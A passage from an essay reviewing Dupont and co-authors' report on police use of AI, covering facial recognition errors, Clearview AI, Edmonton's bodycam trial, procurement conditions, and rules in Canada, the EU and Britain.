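Some officers skipped that check. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, some made too few further enquiries, and others submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. England's police and crime commissioners had already said in December 2025, in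 a statement from their association, the APCC, that they knew of no one harmed by the bias, but they put this down to "luck" rather than "design". In January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that POST links to the technology.

American police have made the same mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

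Officers can also introduce bias before the software runs. With a handheld system, an officer photographs someone with a phone and runs a search on the spot. In South Wales, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned this way in 2025, but about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). A perfectly accurate program would not change those figures, because the officers chose whom to scan. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 London officers were trying out the same kind of device by November 2026.

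### China's cameras and Ontario's casinos

Dupont and his co-authors described China as a leader in using facial recognition in public places. Citing press reports, they put the number of cameras at about 200 million, with 400 million more due by 2020. Police had used the technology to arrest wanted people at a concert, and one school had used it to check whether pupils were paying attention. The researchers feared that China was building a "supra-judicial system" that would treat antisocial behaviour like crime, then detect and punish it automatically on a scale nobody could oversee.

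This danger would grow as the software became more accurate. One of their examples shows why accuracy is not enough. A Chinese system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after a camera caught her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. The software had recognised her face correctly, but she was not there, and the match was wrongly treated as proof of an offence.

Their account of punishment is less reliable. They describe a social credit score from which citizens lose points for jaywalking, paying bills late or criticising the government. China had no single national score of this kind. Some cities tested points schemes, but the bans on air and rail travel came mainly from blacklists of people who had defied court judgments.

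Dupont and co-authors accept one example of facial recognition, its use in Ontario's casinos. People with a gambling addiction can put themselves on an exclusion list, and staff politely ask them to leave if the software recognises them at the entrance. Dupont and co-authors think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks here, but do not explain at length why this case differs from the other examples.

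Unlike people in a national police database, the gamblers on the list asked to be there. The list is also far smaller, so the software is less likely to find a lookalike. A mistaken match leads to an awkward conversation at the door rather than a night in a cell. But the cameras also have to scan all the other customers, who have not agreed to this.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used similar technology without these protections. It scanned shoppers for people it suspected of stealing, who had not volunteered for any list. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted and banned customers because of bad matches, and that an 11-year-old girl was searched. Federal regulators barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Ontario's scheme would lose much of its justification if the casinos added suspected cheats to the list or shared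 their cameras with the police.

### Images, gunshots and phones

PhotoDNA, developed by Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid, finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. It converts a picture to black and white, resizes it, divides it into a grid and measures the shading in each part to produce a string of numbers called a hash. The program compares this hash with those of images already identified as illegal, and people can review the matches. A resized or slightly altered copy still produces a similar hash. Dupont and co-authors include PhotoDNA in their survey of AI, although it follows a fixed procedure and does not learn from examples.

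The program lets companies such as Facebook and Google check enormous numbers of pictures without employees looking at each one. Microsoft says it cannot recognise people or objects, so it poses less risk of mistaken identity than facial recognition does. But it misses any image that is not in the database, including new material made with AI image generators. Companies also have to scan the files of people whom nobody suspects, and the same method would find copies of a banned political cartoon if someone added its hash to the database.

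Gunshot detection uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood and software trained on recordings to distinguish gunfire from other city noise. A shot reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, which allows the software to calculate where it came from. A person confirms the sound before alerting the police. Police forces argue that the system detects shootings that residents have stopped reporting or are afraid to report, which would fill one of the gaps in the records used for crime forecasts. However, a firework mistaken for gunfire could send armed officers to a street where they expect a gunman. Residents may also object to permanent microphones, which police tend to want in neighbourhoods they already watch closely.

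Dupont and his co-authors mention that Toronto approved a system from the American company ShotSpotter in July 2018, days after a mass shooting. The police abandoned the plan in early 2019 over legal concerns. Chicago signed a $23 million contract with ShotSpotter in 2018 and switched off its sensors in 2024.

Magnet AXIOM, from Magnet Forensics in Waterloo, Ontario, extracts data from seized phones and computers and uses machine learning to search conversations for language that may show an adult luring a child. The company says this will change how police conduct interviews and arrests. An investigator with several phones and years of messages needs a way to decide what to read first, but there is a danger of reading only what the program flags. It may flag a joke, miss coded language, or overlook a message that would clear the suspect. A seized phone also contains the private conversations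 of everyone who wrote to its owner. Language models can now interpret long exchanges far better than the 2018 tools could, which makes them less likely to misread jokes and coded language but also makes it more tempting to search everything.

### Police reports drafted by AI

The American company Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, announced in June 2018 that it wanted AI to review and annotate body-camera video, and eventually to help write police reports, which would give officers more time for other work. This was still a plan when Dupont and his co-authors wrote about it. In 2024 Axon began selling Draft One, which uses a language model to draft reports from body-camera audio. The officer then corrects and signs the draft. Some police forces now use the product.

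A draft based on a video's soundtrack leaves out silent actions, such as a hand moving towards a pocket. The model may also misunderstand a remark or add a wrong detail. The video can expose some of these errors, but it cannot show what the officer noticed or why the officer decided to act, and courts rely on the report for that. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything down may come to remember the incident as the draft describes it. Unless the force keeps the original draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell which words came from the officer. Some officers will sign the report without reading it at the end of a long shift, and a signature does not show whether the officer checked the text.

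## Accountability: buying, inspecting and overseeing police AI

An officer who signs an AI-drafted report is answerable for its contents, but it is harder to hold anyone answerable for the software. The company that built it may refuse to explain it, and the police force that bought it may be unable to. Dupont and his co-authors try to address this through ethical principles and through the purchasing process, since a force has the most power over a supplier before it pays.

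### Ethical principles

Dupont and co-authors compare five ethical frameworks for AI from 2017 and 2018. The French data protection authority drew on 45 debates with about 3,000 people, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence relied on a committee of twelve that included a science fiction writer. A House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE produced two more. More than 500 citizens and experts contributed to the fifth, the Montréal Declaration, an initiative of Dupont's university. According to the researchers, all five include the principles of transparency, benefit to individuals and society, respect for privacy, and accountability.

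Dupont and his co-authors found that none of these frameworks dealt with offenders who might exploit openness to escape legitimate surveillance, or with the conflict between the rights of offenders and those of their victims. For example, deleting street video after a day protects the privacy of everyone in it, but if a victim reports an attack a week later, the only picture of the attacker may be gone. The Lords committee wanted AI never to have autonomous power to deceive people. Read literally, that would rule out a police chatbot that poses as a child to catch abusers.

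They suggest these worries may be slightly premature, since a few researchers were starting to question whether AI could make reliable predictions in highly unstructured fields. This is a weak reason to wait, because the conflict arises as soon as police act on a result, reliable or not. Their pairing of offenders and victims also leaves out most people a street camera scans, who are neither.

For advice specific to policing, Dupont and co-authors turn to Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Christine Rinik, who wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. Babuta and colleagues called for urgent codes of practice on how police try out and use algorithms, and for minimum legal standards on data protection, intelligibility and human rights. They also wanted a formal oversight body that combined police, technical experts and academics. Dupont and co-authors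 add that this body might include members of the public.

Babuta and colleagues also wanted every public contract to require "retroactive deconstruction" of the algorithm, which means that someone can later work out which factors produced a particular prediction. A person police stopped because of a risk score needs this more than a general description of the program.

Dupont and co-authors sum up their position as "human-rights-by-design", a term they take from Jon Penney and colleagues. It means that designers and police should consider the people affected at every stage, from design to later improvements, rather than presume that the machine is right. The principle is hard to disagree with, but a purchasing officer would struggle to check whether a product complies with it.

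### What to ask the seller

Dupont and co-authors take the purchasing conditions, which are more practical, from a guide for government buyers that Gretchen Greene published in November 2018 through Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A police force should be able to read the source code and analyse the algorithm. It should also know which data the company used to train the model and which data the model will use in operation. A force can check this fairly easily if it builds a tool from its own records, but an off-the-shelf product may have been trained on data of uncertain origin.

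The buyer should then examine the variables, the facts the model uses to make a prediction. A parole program could use eye colour, taste in music or the apps on someone's phone if it had the data. Some of these facts may stand in for race or income, so removing race from the list does not make the result neutral. Dupont and co-authors want buyers to find out which variables have the most effect and understand why. This works for a parole score but not for facial recognition, where the inputs are the pixels of a photograph.

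Companies defend secrecy by arguing that competitors could copy their product and that criminals who understood a neural network could manipulate it. Dupont and his co-authors reply that a public body should at least be able to inspect how a tool makes decisions affecting citizens. Their main example of the conflict is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, refused to let defendants or journalists examine the algorithm.

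The companies' two arguments are reasons not to publish the code, but they are not reasons to withhold it from a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. This access would help the police more than a defendant, who has to challenge the result in open court. The Court of Appeal in London considered a related problem in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The judges found this commercially understandable, but held that the force still had its own duty to find out whether the software was biased.

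Reading the code of a learned model may reveal little. In a program like PredPol, the code contains the rule that ranks the boxes on the map. In a neural network, the code mostly contains instructions for multiplying numbers. What the model has learned is stored in those numbers, and there may be many millions of them. Two facial recognition programs could run identical code and make different mistakes because their makers trained them on different photographs. An inspector who read the code could learn how the program prepares pictures, which threshold it applies and what it stores, but not whether it confuses black women with one another more often than it does white men.

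Testing can answer that question. The National Physical Laboratory's test of custody-photograph searches did not depend on reading the code. Dupont and his co-authors accept that nobody may be able to fully explain a deep learning result, but they still expect understanding the code to reduce unforeseen bias. For facial recognition, a contractual right to test the product on local pictures and publish the results would probably do more to reduce bias than understanding the code.

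They also recommend an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom the system will affect and how, done before anyone uses it. It should cover the harm from wrongly flagging someone and from missing someone, and compare the results with decisions that people now make alone. It should also estimate how much retraining staff will need and whether jobs will disappear.

A large police database attracts thieves, and someone might also tamper with the data to change a prediction, for example to lower a gang member's risk score. Dupont and his co-authors therefore want police forces to audit bidding companies and their IT contractors before completing any purchase.

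The contract should settle who owns improvements to a model that keeps learning from police data, and what the system will cost over its lifetime. Greene recommends a trial period and clear criteria for success. Dupont and his co-authors add that a force should ask for a warranty covering effectiveness and liability for failures.

A trial can also benefit the seller. In 2017 Axon offered free body cameras to any interested police department. It also agreed to a free trial in Winnipeg, where police planned to test 40 cameras for six months from June 2026, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Winnipeg police to launch body camera program next week* (2026). By the end of a trial that long, officers are used to the equipment, and returning it may feel like a loss. Police can more easily decline to buy it if they set their criteria before the trial starts.

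Few police forces have the staff to do all this checking. Dupont and his co-authors cite a New Zealand government survey in which 10 of 14 agencies brought outside experts into their own development projects. This arrangement is meant to let an agency gain expertise while keeping control. Vancouver's police developed GeoDASH in a similar way. The New Zealand figure shows that the approach was common, but not that it produced better systems.

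### Clearview AI and Montréal's cameras

The Canadian cases that follow, involving the national police, Montréal and Edmonton, came after the 2018 report, and the judgements on them are not Dupont's.

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, and sold police a tool for searching them by face. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began using it in October 2019 and at first wrongly told the federal Privacy Commissioner that it was not. In June 2021 the commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because a public body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP had said it used the tool mainly to rescue sexually abused children, but it could not satisfactorily account for most of its searches. It also disputed that the law required it to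 check how a supplier had obtained the data.

Asking where Clearview got its photographs would have exposed the problem, but inspecting its code would not have. Dupont and his co-authors' condition on data covers the source of the photographs, because it applies to the data a tool uses in operation as well as to its training data.

Castets-Renard, Guiraud and Avril-Gagnon (2020) report in *Cadre juridique applicable à l'utilisation de la reconnaissance faciale* that police in Edmonton, Calgary, Vancouver, Toronto and Halifax also used Clearview. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta learned of its use by some Edmonton police employees only after a data breach at Clearview affected the company's client list. Clearview offered free trial accounts to individual officers, so they could start using the tool before their force had considered buying it. Greene's conditions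 apply only if somebody makes a purchase, so they would not cover this kind of appropriation.

In February 2026, Biometric Update's *iMotion Security deploying ROC video analytics for Montreal police* reported that Montréal's police had awarded the Quebec company iMotion Security a five-year contract to install ROC Watch, made by the Colorado company ROC, on 46 cameras. ROC Watch can recognise faces and number plates, but the police say they will not use all of its biometric and surveillance functions. They say the system is for "extreme security situations" and that investigators will search video only for known items such as a vehicle, a backpack or a piece of clothing.

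The restriction is sensible, but it covers only how the police intend to use the product. The software can still match faces, so a later police chief could change the policy without buying anything new. The force could make its promise firmer by having the supplier disable face matching and by requiring a new impact assessment and a public decision before anyone turns it on. It should also ask for tests of the searches Montréal plans to run, such as finding a red jacket, because ROC's good results in American government tests of facial recognition are little evidence of how well its software does this.

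### Axon's ethics board and the Edmonton trial

In April 2018 Axon set up an ethics board of outside experts to advise it on AI. Dupont and co-authors called the commitment "laudable" but could not tell whether the board had influenced any product. They also noted that Axon had applied for a patent on real-time facial recognition.

The board had some influence over Axon and could embarrass it, but had no power to stop it. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon put the idea aside. But in 2022 the company announced a drone armed with a Taser, and board members resigned in protest. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story, puts the number at eight, while Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) puts it at nine. Axon then suspended the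 drone project.

Axon returned to facial recognition in Edmonton. From 3 December 2025, up to 50 officers there wore the company's first face-matching body cameras, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. It ran whenever an officer was recording but didn't alert the officer. Specially trained officers were to review possible matches later.

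This was a careful way to begin, since no officer could stop the wrong person because of a false alert. But it also meant the trial could not show whether alerts make officers safer, which is the police's stated reason for wanting them. The announcement gave no figure for what would count as success. The cameras operated only in daylight, so the trial would provide little evidence about night patrols.

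The trial met the other conditions less well. Axon refused to name the company that supplied the face-matching software. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the company as Corsight AI, whose software Essex Police had also used. Knowing the supplier's name, outsiders judging the Edmonton trial can look up how the Essex system did in the British tests.

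Edmonton's police submitted a privacy impact assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went live. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected that the law makes no exception for pilots. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for a response. Even if the police were right about the law, submitting an assessment one day before a trial leaves little time to change the trial's design.

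The civilian Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, because it regarded the trial as a test to collect data. Its chair, Ben Henderson, defends the trial's legality. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab argues that the trial had no legal basis. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she describes the system as probably the riskiest police surveillance algorithm she has observed in Canada. Barry Friedman, who once chaired Axon's ethics board, thinks that local legislators should debate such a step and that Axon should publish its own evaluations.

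A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial by three weeks, into January. In April 2026 the commission was still expecting a report from the police. Henderson said the report must come before any further action.

### Rules in Canada, the European Union and Britain

Edmonton's police and their critics could disagree so completely because Canada has few rules specific to police AI. Perrin found that, as of March 2026, it lacked even a statement of principles. Gibbons reports in *Canadian police urged to take a 'steady, cautious approach' to AI* that a second University of British Columbia report called for independent oversight and common standards. General laws on privacy and human rights still apply, as does the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Since 2020 the federal government has required an algorithmic impact assessment for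 many automated administrative decisions, but that rule does not bind city or provincial police.

Castets-Renard and her colleagues had already judged the law inadequate in 2020. Dupont sat on the advisory committee for their study but was not one of its authors. The researchers recommended weighing the benefits against the harm to liberty, strengthening privacy law, and passing a specific, restrictive law if police were to use facial recognition at all. They supported a privacy bill then before Quebec's legislature, but warned that facial recognition also carries risks unrelated to personal data. Quebec passed the bill in 2021, and public bodies there must now assess the effects on privacy before acquiring a system that handles personal information.

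In Ontario, the task falls to local police boards because the province has no framework of its own. London's board borrowed from the boards in York, Peel and Toronto, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework* (April 2026). Two documents also offer advice but don't have the force of a statute. Ontario's privacy commissioner issued guidelines in 2024 on searching mugshot databases with facial recognition, and the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) has examined AI across the criminal justice system, from policing to appeals.

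The Peel Police Service Board, which oversees policing in a large region west of Toronto, held three public consultations in late 2025 before writing its AI policy. Participants accepted AI that would reduce paperwork, but wanted mandatory privacy and human rights assessments, tests for bias, and a person responsible for every decision affecting someone's rights. The board's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) says the community should shape policy before police consider or buy a technology. That is the right order, although Peel's police had already started using facial recognition on mugshots in 2024.

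The European Union has stricter rules. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, since police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also mostly excludes forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. The Act separately prohibits building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own.

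European police may use live facial recognition in public only to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious offences. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, though police can start before getting approval in an emergency. A live version of Edmonton's system would be hard to justify under these rules, because most of the people on its lists were listed because of a caution flag rather than a serious warrant.

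Many other police uses, including facial recognition searches made after a crime, count as high-risk under the Act. The duties for these systems resemble Greene's conditions and include checks on training data, records of how the system operates, and human oversight. Regulators can demand the source code only if documents and testing have proved insufficient. An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

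Britain has relied more on general law, police guidance and the courts. British police made 1,300 arrests with live facial recognition in two years, according to the Daily Herald, and the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework only in December 2025. The judges in the Bridges case also ruled that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces then wrote more detailed policies, and London's policy survived a court challenge. But a court can act only after someone sues, and Bridges won his appeal in August 2020, more than two and a half years after he first passed the cameras in December 2017.
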